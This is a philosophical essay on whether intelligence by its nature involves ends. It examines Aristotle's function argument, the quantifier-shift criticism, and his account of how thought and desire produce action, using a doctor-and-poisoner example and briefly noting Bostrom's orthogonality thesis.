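# Does Intelligence Require Ends? Aristotle on Reason and Flourishing, and the Later Debate

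## The question and four possible answers

Philosophers disagree about whether intelligence by its nature involves having ends, in the sense of seeking something or taking something to be good. Aristotle, who taught in Athens in the fourth century BC, discussed reasoning about action as part of an account of how to live well. He held that nobody reasons really well about action without good character. Many modern writers instead treat intelligence as the ability to solve problems, whatever purpose the solutions serve.

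An old pair of characters, the doctor and the poisoner, illustrates the disagreement. Both know the same drugs, doses and antidotes. They read symptoms equally well, plan equally far ahead, and get the result they want equally often, but the doctor wants to heal people and the poisoner wants to kill them. Are the two equally intelligent?

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates wins agreement that whoever is best at preventing a disease is also best at producing one, and that a good keeper of anything is therefore a good thief. Immanuel Kant used the example of a doctor and a poisoner in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He wrote that the rules for curing a patient and the rules for killing one are "of equal value" because each serves its purpose perfectly. Neither passage settles the question, because both are about skill and intelligence may involve more than skill.

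An end is the purpose for which someone does or seeks something, and a means is whatever serves that end. The doctor grinds a leaf to make a medicine, gives the medicine to steady a heartbeat, and steadies the heartbeat for the patient's health. The chain may stop at health, or the doctor may want healthy patients in order to earn a fee. A final end is one that a person seeks for itself and not for anything further. The poisoner might kill for an inheritance and want the inheritance for a comfortable life, and the doctor might want the fee for the same reason. Anyone who thinks that intelligence needs good ends therefore has to say which ends in the chain must be good.

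Philosophers also distinguish theoretical reason, which is about what to believe (does foxglove slow the heart?), from practical reason, which is about what to do (should this patient have any?). The doctor and the poisoner can agree on every theoretical question and still act in opposite ways. Ends plainly have some place in practical reason. It is much less obvious whether they have one in theoretical reason, and an argument about one kind of reason does not necessarily apply to the other.

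### What "constitutive" means

The dispute is about which features are constitutive of intelligence, meaning part of what makes it intelligence. Chess is the usual illustration of a constitutive feature. According to Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, someone who moves the pieces by the rules but doesn't try to reach checkmate, or at least a draw, is not playing chess. Players may also want to enjoy the game or teach an opponent something, but they can give up those aims and still be playing. Katsafanas says an activity constitutively aims at a goal if every instance of the activity aims at that goal, and if aiming at it is part of what makes something an instance of the activity.

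The second part matters because a feature can accompany something, or help cause it, without being part of what it is. If everyone who ever played chess had enjoyed it, a bored player would still be possible, and would still be playing chess. Enjoyment might also cause good play, since people who like the game practise more. Similarly, if every intelligent animal wants food, or if curious children learn faster than incurious ones, those facts bear on how intelligence arises and what accompanies it, but they don't settle what intelligence is.

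Good ends might instead be an ideal for intelligence, something that the best intelligence would have and ordinary intelligence often lacks. Brilliant play is an ideal of this kind in chess, and most players never come near it. A player who slides a rook along a diagonal has stopped playing chess, but a blunder that hands the opponent an easy checkmate is still a move, as Ferrero points out in *Constitutivism, Moral*.

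An obvious objection to the chess example is that people sometimes play to lose, as when a parent lets a child win. Katsafanas replies that the parent is playing a variant of chess, or a more complex version of it, in which a further aim overrules the aim of checkmate. Calling this simply "playing chess" is like describing a candidate at a job interview as "talking", which is true but leaves out the important part. The reply is reasonable for chess, where the rules define winning. It would be dangerous to use for intelligence, which has no such rules, because someone who believed that intelligence needs an end could dismiss every example of aimless intelligence as intelligence only in a modified sense, and no example could then count against the belief.

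### The four positions

On the neutral view, intelligence is an ability that can exist with any ends or with none. The best-known recent statement of something close to this view is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) when writing about possible artificial minds. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. *The Domain of Orthogonality* quotes Bostrom's definition of intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) stresses that this notion involves no judgement of value. Strictly, the thesis covers only half of the neutral view, because it concerns which final goals can go with intelligence and does not address whether intelligence could exist with no goal at all.

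The other three positions all tie intelligence to ends. The some-end claim is that something is intelligent only if it has, or is directed at, some end. Any end meets this requirement, including the poisoner's. The apparent-good claim is that something is intelligent only if it pursues ends that it takes to be good. It may be wrong about them, as a poisoner may be in thinking that the victim deserves to die. The true-good claim is that something is fully intelligent only if its ends are in fact good.

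| Position | The poisoner compared with the doctor | What would refute the position |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral view | Equally intelligent | A proof that having an end, or an end of a certain kind, is part of being intelligent |
| Some-end claim | Equally intelligent, since both have ends | One possible being that is intelligent and has no end |
| Apparent-good claim | Equally intelligent, if the poisoner sees some good in the killing | One possible intelligent being that sees nothing good in the ends it pursues |
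| True-good claim | Not fully intelligent, if the poisoner's ends are bad | One possible being with bad ends whose intelligence lacks nothing |

The original pair of characters separates only the true-good claim from the others. Testing the some-end claim requires a third character, such as a pharmacologist who knows everything the doctor knows but wants nothing. Testing the apparent-good claim requires a poisoner who sees no good in killing, not even money, relief or amusement. These people need only be possible, because the claims are about what intelligence is, not about who exists. But a critic can always doubt whether anyone has really imagined the pharmacologist or has only put the words together.

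The apparent-good claim implies the some-end claim, since anything that pursues an end it takes to be good has an end. The reverse does not hold, because an animal might seek food without any view about what is good.

The true-good claim is only about full intelligence, so it implies that a fully intelligent being has ends but leaves open whether a moderately intelligent one must have any. Even for a fully intelligent being, it implies the apparent-good claim only with the further premise that such a being would recognise its good ends as good. A child, for example, can want what is good for it without thinking of it as good. Anyone who denies that any ends are in fact good must either reject the true-good claim or conclude that nothing is ever fully intelligent.

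The neutral view is incompatible with all three of its rivals if it covers every degree of intelligence. But a person can reject half of it and keep the other half by holding that an intelligent being must want something, though it may want anything. This position is easy to overlook, and it is consistent with Bostrom's thesis. A proof that every thinker seeks something would refute the neutral view, but it would give no reason to think that the poisoner is less intelligent than the doctor.

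### Ability, exercise and excellence

The question is hard partly because "intelligence" can mean an ability, the exercise of that ability, or an excellence for which people praise someone. A doctor has the ability even when asleep, and exercises it when working out why a patient has a fever. When colleagues call the doctor intelligent, they are often praising the doctor's good judgment.

The neutral view is most plausible as a claim about the ability, since plenty of people know how to play chess and have no wish ever to play again. The some-end claim is more plausible about the exercise of the ability, since people usually work something out for a purpose. But what is true of the exercise need not be true of the ability. Every game of chess needs players who try for checkmate, but a person can know how to play without trying for it. A defender of the some-end claim could answer that an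 ability is always an ability to do something, so whatever belongs to the doing is part of the definition of the ability. The ability to play chess may well be the ability to try for checkmate, but a person can have that ability and never use it.

The concept of excellence involves the good more directly. *Nicomachean Ethics Book VI*, a set of university notes on Aristotle, contrasts practical wisdom with pottery. A potter who makes shoddy pots is still practising pottery, but nobody can practise practical wisdom badly, since consistently bad results mean that the person was exercising something else. An excellence can still be an ability, however. In *Aristotle on the Virtues of Thought*, Reeve (2006) describes practical wisdom as a "dispositional capacity" for acting, just as art is one for making things. It is a trained capacity, and its name implies doing well.

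If "intelligent" is a word of that sort, the true-good claim becomes much easier to defend but less surprising. It would mean that the poisoner does not deserve a certain compliment, even if the poisoner can work out everything the doctor can. A more ambitious defender has to show that bad ends involve some failure of thought, for instance that the poisoner has overlooked or misunderstood something.

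### Goals and internal standards

A person who idly adds seven and eight and gets sixteen has made a mistake, even if getting the sum right was never a goal. Having a goal means aiming at something, but addition has an internal standard, a measure of success that belongs to the activity whether or not the person adding aims to meet it.

The two are easy to confuse because philosophers use the word "aim" for both. They often say that belief aims at truth. Singh argues in *What's in an Aim?* that this cannot describe what believers are trying to do, since most beliefs do not come from a deliberate attempt to reach the truth, and some come from wishful thinking. Singh quotes the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood's remark that beliefs are "not little archers armed with little bows and arrows". Still, a belief is correct if and only if it is true, and on the view that Singh favours, this standard comes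 from the nature of belief. Singh suggests that fear is similar. It is correct only when its object is dangerous, whatever the frightened person is trying to achieve.

Anything that has beliefs is then subject to a standard of truth. This claim is weaker than the some-end claim, because an end is something for whose sake a thing is done or sought, and a standard can apply to a thinker who does nothing for its sake. The pharmacologist who wants nothing would still have true and false beliefs about drugs. Deriving an end from the standard requires a further argument that nothing could count as thinking unless it was in some way trying to meet the standard.

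Medicine shows how the distinction applies to the opening case. Aristotle accepted that medical knowledge can produce both health and disease, because to understand one is to understand the other. But he held that medicine is knowledge of health in its own right, and of disease only as the absence of health. It is therefore natural to say that health is the internal standard of medicine, and that the poisoner violates this standard despite knowing the subject perfectly. Yet this judges the poisoner only as a practitioner of medicine, and the planning may still be faultless. The true-good claim would follow only if good ends were part of the internal standard of practical thinking as such, which no fact about medicine could establish.

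### Aristotle's words

Aristotle had no single word for "intelligence". Translators and dictionaries connect it with at least four Greek words.

*Nous* is intellect, or the direct grasp of something. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, W. D. Ross translates it as "intuitive reason" and Martin Ostwald as "intelligence". *Synesis* is good judgement about practical matters, especially about what other people say of them. Ostwald translates it as "understanding", but F. H. Peters uses "intelligence". In Peters's translation of *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle contrasts intelligence, which only discerns, with prudence, which issues orders. "Prudence" is Peters's word for *phronesis*, usually translated as "practical wisdom", though Russell uses "practical intelligence or wisdom" in *Practical Unintelligence and the Vices*. According to Tafazzoli and Faridzadeh, in *Aristotelian 'Phronesis' and the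 dilemma of its translation*, translators of *phronesis* have conveyed only the parts of its meaning that they understood.

*Deinotes*, or cleverness, is the ability to achieve whatever aim a person has set, good or bad. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* translates it as "cunning". It is closer to what Bostrom means by intelligence than *nous*, *phronesis* or *synesis*, which the English–Greek dictionary on the LSJ website lists under "intelligence". That entry omits *deinotes*, but LSJ's entry for "wit" lists it next to *synesis* under "cleverness".

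The answer can depend on which Greek term "intelligence" stands for. Aristotle thought that *phronesis* requires good character but *deinotes* does not.

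## Aristotle's argument from human function to flourishing

Aristotle's best-known argument connecting reason with the good comes in Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, well before he discusses practical wisdom and cleverness. He argues that the best life for a human being is, roughly, a life of using reason well. This conclusion is about human beings and what is good for them, so it doesn't establish that reason by its nature seeks the good. But the argument comes close enough to proving this that we can identify the missing premise.

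### One end for everything?

In *From Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, a selection in W. D. Ross's translation, Aristotle begins by observing that every art, inquiry, action and pursuit "is thought to aim at some good". Medicine aims at health, shipbuilding at a ship, and strategy at victory. Some ends are products, like the ship, and others are activities. Aristotle ranks an end above those pursued for its sake. People make bridles for riding, and armies ride to win, so victory ranks above good riding and good riding above good bridles.

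He opens the next chapter by supposing that we want some end for its own sake and want everything else for the sake of that end. He also supposes that we do not choose everything for the sake of something else, since our choices would then go on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain". If a doctor grinds a leaf only to make a medicine, makes the medicine only to steady a heartbeat, and so on without limit, nothing in the series gives the doctor a reason to begin. If both suppositions are true, he concludes, the end we want for its own sake must be the chief good. He assigns the study of this good to politics, because politics settles which sciences a city's people should learn and how far they should take them.

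Many philosophers think Aristotle makes a mistake here. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), criticised his proof of a final end. According to Green's *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift* (2015), she charges him with moving from "all chains of means and ends must stop somewhere" to "there is somewhere that all chains must stop". Green compares this to inferring that all fathers have the same child because every father has a child. Another common comparison, found in *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2*, is that all roads end somewhere but do not all end in the same place. Logicians call the mistake a quantifier shift, because it swaps the order of "for every" and "there is". If P(x, y) means that people pursue x for the sake of y, the premise is ∀x∃y P(x, y), which can be true even when the conclusion, ∃y∀x P(x, y), is false.

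Some critics find the mistake in the first sentence of the book, where Aristotle concludes that the good is "that at which all things aim". If "the good" means one particular thing, the inference is plainly bad. But Aristotle says in I.7 that people choose honour, pleasure, reason and every virtue for their own sake, so he can hardly have thought that they aim at only one thing. Green follows David Oderberg in taking "the good" to mean goodness in general, which is related to health or victory as colour is to red. On this reading, Aristotle claims only that the things people aim at are goods of one kind or another.

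The sentence about empty desire is harder to defend. *Aristotle on the Best Good* (Vranas 2005) lists Anscombe, Peter Geach and J. L. Ackrill among those who think Aristotle fallaciously infers that there is a single end. Others, including Anthony Kenny and Richard Kraut, think he may not commit this fallacy, because he only supposes that there is a single end and need not be trying to prove it. But, as Ackrill saw, this defence leaves the remark about endless choice with no purpose in the sentence.

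Vranas, developing a neglected proposal by Michael Wedin, finds a use for it. If (A) there is an end for whose sake people pursue every end, itself included, and (B) there is some end that people do not pursue for the sake of any other, then exactly one end fits both descriptions. Neither supposition implies the other. People pursue everything else for the sake of the end in (A), the top end, so nothing else can be the end in (B). Since (B) guarantees that such an end exists, it must be the top end. There cannot be a second top end, because people would then pursue the first for the sake of the second, which (B) rules out.

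So the main inference is valid, though Vranas finds a smaller gap in Aristotle's support for (B). If people chose everything for the sake of something else, their choices might form a circle instead of going on to infinity. Someone might work in order to earn, earn in order to eat, and eat in order to have the strength to work. Green replies that (B) is meant to exclude circles, which Aristotle would have counted as a kind of infinity. Aristotle may have intended this, but he also thinks that people pursue some things for their own sake. Vranas points out that this is itself a circle with one member, so a ban on circles would exclude it too.

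The larger difficulty is (A), which logic alone cannot establish. Aristotle's ranking of bridle-making under riding, and riding under strategy, supports (A) only if every pursuit belongs to a single ranking. Someone who plays the flute in the evening is not obviously doing it for the city, or for the same end as the rest of the day's activities. Aristotle seems to have seen this, since he allows in I.7 that action may have several ends, in which case the good will be all of them.

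A single end also looks more or less implausible depending on what sort of end it is. In *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, Hardie (1965) contrasted an inclusive end, the harmonious achievement of a person's various other ends, with a dominant end, which is one of those ends ranked above the rest. Hardie thought Aristotle ought to have chosen the inclusive kind but in fact chose a dominant end, philosophy. An inclusive end is much easier to believe in, since most people want their aims to fit together. But it rules out very little, because even a poisoner's desires for money, comfort and revenge can fit together harmoniously.

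Anscombe rejected the proof of a final end but kept a more modest result, that nobody could act intentionally unless people's reasons for acting sometimes formed chains. This is a good reason to connect acting on purpose with having ends, but it does not restrict what those ends are, and it does not apply to the pharmacologist who wants nothing and so does nothing.

### The function argument

Aristotle's name for the chief good is *eudaimonia*, which Ross translates as "happiness" and others as "flourishing". People always choose it for itself and never for the sake of anything else, he says in I.7, whereas they choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue partly for its sake. He admits that calling happiness the chief good sounds like a platitude. Nearly everyone agrees on the word, but the same person may identify happiness with health when ill and with wealth when poor. To say something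 more definite, he asks what the *ergon* of a human being is. The word means "work" or "task", and translators usually put "function". The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If a thing has a function, its good lies in performing that function well.
2. Human beings have a function.
3. The human function is activity of the soul that involves reason.
4. To perform a function well is to perform it with the excellence that belongs to it.
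5. Therefore the human good is activity of the soul with excellence, over a complete life.

Aristotle illustrates the first premise with flute-players and sculptors, whose good seems to lie in their work. He reaches the third premise by elimination. A soul, for Aristotle, is a set of capacities that make a thing alive, so plants and animals have souls too. Human beings share nutrition and growth with plants, and perception with the horse and the ox. This leaves an active life of the part of the soul that has reason, which includes both the part that thinks and the part that thought can guide, such as the emotions. The fourth premise depends on the Greek word *aretē*, which means both "excellence" and "virtue". A lyre-player's function is to play the lyre, and a good lyre-player plays it well. Aristotle thinks that a good human being likewise performs the human function well.

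The conclusion makes happiness an activity, not a feeling or a condition that a person can be in while doing nothing. Aristotle remarks in I.5 that a person could have every virtue and be asleep for a lifetime, and that nobody would call that person happy unless defending a theory at all costs. He adds "in a complete life" because, as he puts it, one swallow does not make a summer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, he also thinks that happiness takes some luck, since people without friends, wealth or power have fewer opportunities to act well. Aristotle says that if there are several virtues, the activity should accord with "the best and most complete". *What is 'the best and most perfect virtue'?* (Baker 2019) reports that some scholars identify this virtue with theoretical wisdom, which would make contemplation the best activity, and that others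 read the phrase more inclusively.

### Why a function, and why reason?

Aristotle supports the second premise mainly by asking questions. He asks whether a carpenter and a tanner have functions while a human being has none, and whether a whole person has a function as eyes, hands and feet do. Neither comparison is a good argument. A carpenter has a function because he took up a trade, which is not how anyone becomes human. An eye has one because of what it does for the body, and it is unclear what larger thing a person would serve in the same way. According to the abstract of a talk by Samuel Baker, on the page for the University of Oxford's *Workshop in Ancient Philosophy* (2026), there is "no consensus whatsoever" about how to interpret the passage, and some prominent commentators find the reasoning embarrassingly weak.

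Part of the difficulty comes from hearing "function" as "purpose". A tin opener has a purpose because somebody made it for opening tins. Korsgaard (2008), in *Aristotle's Function Argument*, argues that Aristotle instead means how a thing does what it does. Human beings do things by making rational choices, and no maker need have assigned them this task. Rachel Barney similarly defines a thing's function as "the activity proper to or characteristic of it" (quoted in Baker 2015, *The Concept of Ergon*). According to *Essentialism and Pluralism in Aristotle's 'Function Argument' (NE 1.7)*, the premise is likewise undemanding, because modern readers need only be willing to analyse human beings as a logical category according to certain rules. This reading also makes the carpenter and the tanner less puzzling. Both choose means to ends in their work, so each already does a particular job in the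 characteristically human way.

The weaker the notion of function, though, the harder the first premise is to defend. A volcano has a characteristic way of behaving, but nothing is good for a volcano, so it is unclear why a thing's good should lie in its characteristic activity. According to BMCR's *Living together* (2025), a review of Jennifer Whiting's collected essays, she holds that an account of a kind's function already involves some idea of what benefits members of that kind. Volcanoes then have no function in the relevant sense, and the first premise is secure. But observing that people reason no longer establishes that reasoning is their function. One must already have some idea that reasoning benefits them, and must also accept that living things have a good of their own, which needs a separate defence.

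Korsgaard and Barney make it more plausible that human beings have a function, and Whiting makes it more plausible that a thing's function is related to its good. A defender of Aristotle needs both claims, with "function" meaning the same thing in each.

Aristotle arrives at reason by eliminating whatever is not "peculiar to man", but it is also hard to see why the human good should be something peculiar to humans. Only humans gamble and bring lawsuits, yet we don't conclude that the good life consists in doing those things well. And reasoning would be just as important to human life if dolphins could do it too.

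Plato's test in the *Republic* is broader. As Baker quotes it in Reeve's translation, a thing's function is what it alone can do "or what it can do better than anything else". Other blades can cut a vine, but a pruning knife does it best. This test answers the objection about dolphins, provided that they reason less well than people, but not the one about lawsuits. Korsgaard's reading answers both. She takes a thing's function to be the way it does whatever it does, so reason is how people act rather than one of several activities special to them. People eat, fight and bring lawsuits by making choices about them, and an animal that reasoned would do its own things in that way too. Aristotle may not have needed to appeal to what is peculiar to humans. Lee notes in *The Function Argument in the Eudemian Ethics* that the parallel argument in that work, Aristotle's other main treatise on ethics,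 makes no such appeal.

### Good human beings and good lives

In 1957 P. Glassen objected that Aristotle had answered the wrong question. According to *Aristotle and Immoralism* (2005), the objection is that Aristotle seems to answer "What is a good human being?" when he meant to answer "What is good for a human being?" David Bostock seems to treat this as the most serious flaw in the *Ethics*, while other scholars are not troubled by it at all.

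Lee illustrates the gap with a male spider whose mate eats him after mating. By courting and mating he does what males of his species characteristically do, and he may do it very well, but it is not obviously the best thing he could have done for himself. Aristotle notes a human parallel in I.3, that courage has ruined some people. If courage is a human excellence, those people were good members of their species and still came to harm.

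Whiting holds that function and benefit cannot be entirely separate, because the account of a kind's function already includes what benefits its members. This is more persuasive about the kind than about the individual. For example, mating may be good for spiders in general but bad for a male whose mate eats him.

Korsgaard's reply applies only to rational beings. She argues that happiness consists in choosing rationally, and doesn't just result from it, because anyone who acts rationally acts on a conception of what is worth doing and for what purpose. A spider has no such conception. A soldier who holds a bridge may have decided that this is worth doing even at the risk of death, and it would be odd to tell the soldier that a better life lay in doing something less worthwhile. This argument narrows Glassen's gap a good deal but doesn't close it, since people can be wrong about what is worth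 doing, and a life spent acting on that mistake may be bad for the person who lives it.

Lee argues that Aristotle avoids the problem entirely in the *Eudemian Ethics*. There he starts from the goods that a human being can achieve, repeatedly divides them into two groups, and keeps the better one. Goods in the soul are better than goods outside it, activities are better than the states from which they arise, and the best activity is that of the best state, which is virtue. Because he is sorting things that are good for human beings throughout, he never has to infer that a good specimen of a human being has a good life. He does need a series of principles about which goods are better than others, and Lee concedes that some of these may not appeal to modern readers. Someone who doubts that exercising a skill is better than having it will reject an early step.

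A separate objection is that a thief might also reason well. Planning a burglary takes foresight, patience and the ability to revise a plan when something goes wrong. The fourth premise requires excellence in rational activity, but the Greek word for excellence, *aretē*, can apply even to a knife, so the premise does not explicitly require honesty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article reports a common, more general form of this objection, that even if living well consists in exercising some skills, Aristotle has not shown that they include justice, courage and temperance as people ordinarily understand them.

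The same article contains two replies. The more modest one is that Aristotle says his listeners must already have had a good upbringing, so perhaps he never meant to persuade a thief. Whiting takes a similar view. According to BMCR, she thinks the argument can offer "reflective reassurance" to people who are partly virtuous, and at best encourage them to undertake the training they still need. The more ambitious reply is that I.7 is only an outline, as Aristotle himself says, and that he fills it in when he discusses the particular virtues. This is fair to Aristotle, but it means that the case against the thief has to come from those later discussions. They would have to include an account of how the moral virtues could contribute to rational activity at all, a question Korsgaard (2008) takes up in *Aristotle on Function and Virtue*. Until someone answers that question, the function argument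 gives no support to the true-good claim, because a thief or a poisoner could satisfy every premise.

### From reason to the good, and back?

If all four premises are true, Aristotle has derived the human good from reason, since human beings characteristically act with reason and their good consists in doing so well. The argument does not show what reason is for. The good life for a fish presumably includes swimming well, but it does not follow that swimming is an attempt to live well, or that whatever swims is pursuing the good of fish. Someone who takes the neutral view of intelligence can therefore accept Aristotle's argument and agree that creatures like us live best when we use our intelligence well.

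Whiting's reading complicates the derivation of the good from the function, because identifying the human function already requires some idea of what benefits human beings. On Lee's reconstruction, the *Eudemian Ethics* reverses the Nicomachean order. Aristotle defines the highest human good without mentioning the human function, and he could then infer that virtuous activity is the function because it is the best thing people can do. Yet in both cases the good is the good of human beings, and a person might attain it by reasoning even if reasoning does not aim at it.

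To reach a conclusion about reason itself, Aristotle would have to apply the notion of function to reason, not only to the human being who has it. He could start from the premise that a capacity is defined by its proper activity. Sight, for example, is the capacity to see, and nobody could explain what sight is without mentioning seeing. Baker attributes a stronger idea to Aristotle, that a thing's function is the end for the sake of which it exists as the thing it is. In Lee's reconstruction of the *Eudemian Ethics*, one premise identifies a thing's end with its function. So if reason has a function, it has an end, which is its own proper activity.

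This premise is plausible for sight and fairly plausible for reason. It gives reason an internal standard, since a person can reason badly just as a person can see badly, but it leaves open what the proper activity of reason is. If that activity is working out what follows from what, or finding out the truth about drugs and doses, then the poisoner achieves it as often as the doctor does. Reason would be directed at the good only on the further premise that its proper activity is to find out what is good and pursue it, and that premise is close to the claim in dispute. It is also ambiguous, because "what is good" could mean whatever the thinker takes to be good, which would support the apparent-good claim, or what really is good, which would support the true-good claim.

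The premise is more plausible for practical reason than for reason as a whole, because it is hard to describe working out what to do without mentioning something the person wants or thinks worth doing. Aristotle held a version of it for practical reason, but he gives his grounds in his account of how thought and desire together produce action, not in the function argument.

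## Why thought needs desire in order to act

In *De Anima* ("On the Soul") III.9–11, Aristotle begins his account of how thought and desire produce action by asking what in any animal makes it move from one place to another. J. A. Smith's translation, on the website Classics in the History of Psychology, uses "appetite" for every kind of wanting, where many writers now say "desire".

Aristotle first rules out several possible sources of movement. It cannot be the capacity for nutrition and growth, because plants have that and do not move from place to place. It cannot be perception, because some animals perceive but stay in one place all their lives. Intellect does not seem to be the source either. Theoretical thinking is not about what to do, and people can think of something terrifying without judging that they should be afraid. Even when they judge that they should pursue or avoid something,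 weak-willed people may do what they desire instead. Someone who knows medicine is not necessarily healing anybody, so medical knowledge alone cannot cause a treatment.

He then argues that desire alone is not enough to produce movement either, since people who resist temptation follow their intellect even though they want the thing they refuse.

His solution in III.10 depends on there being several kinds of desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025), these are appetite (the desire for pleasure), spirit (the desire for honour and recognition) and wish (rational desire). A guest who refuses a third cup of wine may have an appetite for it but also a wish to be sober in the morning, and the refusal comes from the wish. Aristotle concludes that intellect never moves anyone without desire, because people who act on a calculation are also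 acting on a wish. Appetite, by contrast, can move people against their calculations. But an animal can desire something only if perception, imagination or thought presents it, so desire does not work by itself either.

Every desire is for some end, so the object of desire comes first in the explanation. Suppose a thirsty deer sees a pool. The pool stirs the deer's desire without doing anything itself, and the desire moves the deer's body towards the water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, strictly, the first mover is the deer's awareness of the pool, not the pool itself. A thirsty traveller, for example, will walk towards a mirage even though there is no water there.

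Aristotle says that the object of desire may be "either the real or the apparent good". In his example, intellect may direct a person to hold back for the sake of the future, while a pleasure close at hand seems good without qualification to someone who does not look further ahead. Later philosophers debated whether all desire is for an apparent good, but Aristotle's remark here mainly explains how desire can go wrong.

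The argument is weakest where it introduces wish. The idle doctor and the weak-willed drinker show that thought sometimes fails to move people, not that it needs a desire whenever it succeeds. Aristotle reaches the stronger conclusion by counting the motive behind any calculated action as a wish, and a critic could object that this makes the conclusion true by definition. Even if the critic is right, whoever acts on purpose still has an end. But the wish could have come before the reasoning or resulted from it, and the order matters for David Hume's later view that reason only serves the passions.

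### Choice and practical truth

In *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.2 Aristotle applies the same idea to human action. He understands action more narrowly than movement, since he says the lower animals perceive but have no share in action. His central claim, in the translation titled *Book 6*, is that thought itself "moves nothing" and that only practical thought, which aims at an end, can move anything.

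Action begins with choice, and choice begins with desire and reasoning about how to reach a goal. Aristotle therefore describes choice as "desiderative insight or thoughtful desire". W. D. Ross's translation, on IntraText, has "desiderative reason or ratiocinative desire". Choice is also about the future. Nobody chooses to have sacked Troy, because nobody deliberates about the past.

Since a choice involves both reasoning and desire, it can go wrong in either. A choice is good only if the reasoning is true, the desire is right, and the desire pursues what the reasoning affirms. Suppose the doctor and the poisoner both correctly work out that a certain dose will stop a patient's heart. The doctor avoids that dose and the poisoner gives it. By Aristotle's standard, the poisoner has made a genuine choice but not a good one, because the poisoner's desire is wrong.

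Aristotle also applies this standard to practical thought itself. Contemplative thought is in good condition when it reaches the truth, but practical thought must reach "truth in agreement with right desire". This is very close to the premise that the function argument needed, because it makes right desire part of what practical thought ought to achieve. Yet Aristotle does little in VI.2 to support it. A choice can fail in its thought or in its desire, but it doesn't follow that a bad desire makes the thinking worse. He says in the same chapter that choice requires both intellect and a state of character, so a defender of the neutral view could blame the poisoner's character and find no fault with the poisoner's intellect.

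### From a premise to an action

A short treatise on how animals move contains the examples that philosophers call practical syllogisms. Aristotle, in *De Motu Animalium, Chapter 7*, compares acting with drawing a conclusion. Someone who accepts the two premises of a theoretical argument at once grasps what follows from them. In the practical case, he says, what follows is an action. One of his examples goes like this:

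1. I need a covering.
2. A coat is a covering.
3. So I need a coat.
4. What I need, I ought to make.
5. So I ought to make a coat.

The person then works backwards from the coat to something that can be done now. Aristotle uses letters for these steps, but we can imagine that a coat requires cloth and cloth requires wool, so the person goes to fetch wool. Aristotle says the action follows at once if nothing prevents it.

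Aristotle says that the premises of action are of two kinds, "of the good and of the possible". The end comes in the first line, with the need for a covering. The second line is a fact about coats, and the fourth transfers the need from the end to the means. Without the first line, the pharmacologist who wants nothing would still have all the facts about coats, cloth and wool, and could work out from them that anyone who needs a covering should fetch some wool. The reasoning would be good, but it would not lead the pharmacologist to fetch any.

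The remaining premises matter too, because a person can have the right end and still act badly. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle gives the example that someone may not know that all heavy water is bad, or that this particular water is heavy. He adds in *De Anima* III.11 that the particular judgement does more to start the movement than the general one. People may believe for years that heavy water is bad, but they put down the cup when they notice that its water is heavy.

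Scholars disagree about what these examples are for. On the traditional view, they illustrate how people deliberate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead takes them as an analogy for how awareness of a desired object sets off movement in any animal, and notes that Aristotle never used the term "practical syllogism". His shortest example, in which appetite supplies "I want to drink", perception supplies "this is drink", and the animal drinks, favours this reading. The coat example fits the traditional reading better because it involves working out a series of means, and the encyclopedia accepts that one of the examples concerns deliberation.

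The difference affects how much the examples can prove. If they describe what triggers an action, the agent need only desire the end, which a dog can do without any opinion about what is good. The examples would then support only the some-end claim, and only for things that act. If they describe deliberation, the end can be something the agent judges to be good. Aristotle says in *Book 6*, VI.12, that syllogisms about what to do start from a premise about what is best. This comes much closer to the apparent-good claim, but it applies only to beings that can deliberate.

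### Why medicine cannot choose between healing and harming

Aristotle has a separate argument for the need for desire, based on the nature of expert knowledge. Aristotle, in *Metaphysics* IX.2, contrasts the capacities of lifeless things, such as the capacity of fire to heat, with capacities that involve reason, such as medicine. In IX.5 Aristotle uses the contrast to show that knowledge cannot produce action without help. The argument has six steps:

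1. A non-rational capacity has one kind of effect. Fire can heat things but not cool them.
2. It must produce this effect when it meets a suitable object in the right conditions, as fire heats a pot hanging over it.
3. A rational capacity can produce contrary effects. Medicine can produce both health and disease.
4. If a rational capacity worked in the way that fire does, a doctor who met a patient would make the patient healthy and diseased at the same time.
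5. This is impossible.
6. So something other than the capacity must settle which effect occurs, and this is desire or choice.

Aristotle adds that, under the right conditions, people with a rational capacity must do whichever of the two things they decisively desire. Even if they want to do both at once, they will not, because the capacity does not extend to doing both at once.

*Aristotle's Rational Powers and the Explanation of Action* (Grgić 2020) discusses a passage from *Metaphysics* VII.7 that shows what a doctor's knowledge contributes to treatment. The doctor starts from an account of what health is, such as a balanced state of the body. Warming the patient will produce this balance, and the doctor can do that. The doctor then stops reasoning and begins treatment, following the same steps in reverse. A poisoner could start from the same account and work out how to upset the balance,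 because the account doesn't specify whether to restore it or upset it.

The first five steps make a strong case that medical knowledge does not determine how it is used. The sixth goes further, because something other than desire might determine this. A doctor could toss a coin, for instance. Aristotle could reply that the doctor must still want to follow the result. But a sleepwalking doctor might reach for the nearest bottle without wanting anything in particular. To exclude this case, Aristotle has to deny that the sleepwalker is exercising medical knowledge, and the argument from opposites gives no reason to deny it. He would have to rely on his claim in *De Anima* that an animal's movement from place to place is always for an end.

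The argument also applies only to capacities that have contrary effects. Medicine is one such capacity, and the general ability to plan is another, since it can serve a rescue or a burglary. If Aristotle is right about both, anyone who uses them to act has an end. Like Anscombe's point about chains of reasons, the argument does not apply to a pharmacologist who never acts.

### Does the capacity itself have an end?

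Someone can know medicine without using it. Baker (2020), in *Aristotle on the Nature and Politics of Medicine*, argues that medical knowledge is by its nature directed at health, even in a person who has no wish to heal, because it is knowledge of health first and of disease only as the absence of health. Baker also cites *Eudemian Ethics* II.10, where Aristotle says that the same expertise produces health in accordance with its nature and disease contrary to its nature.

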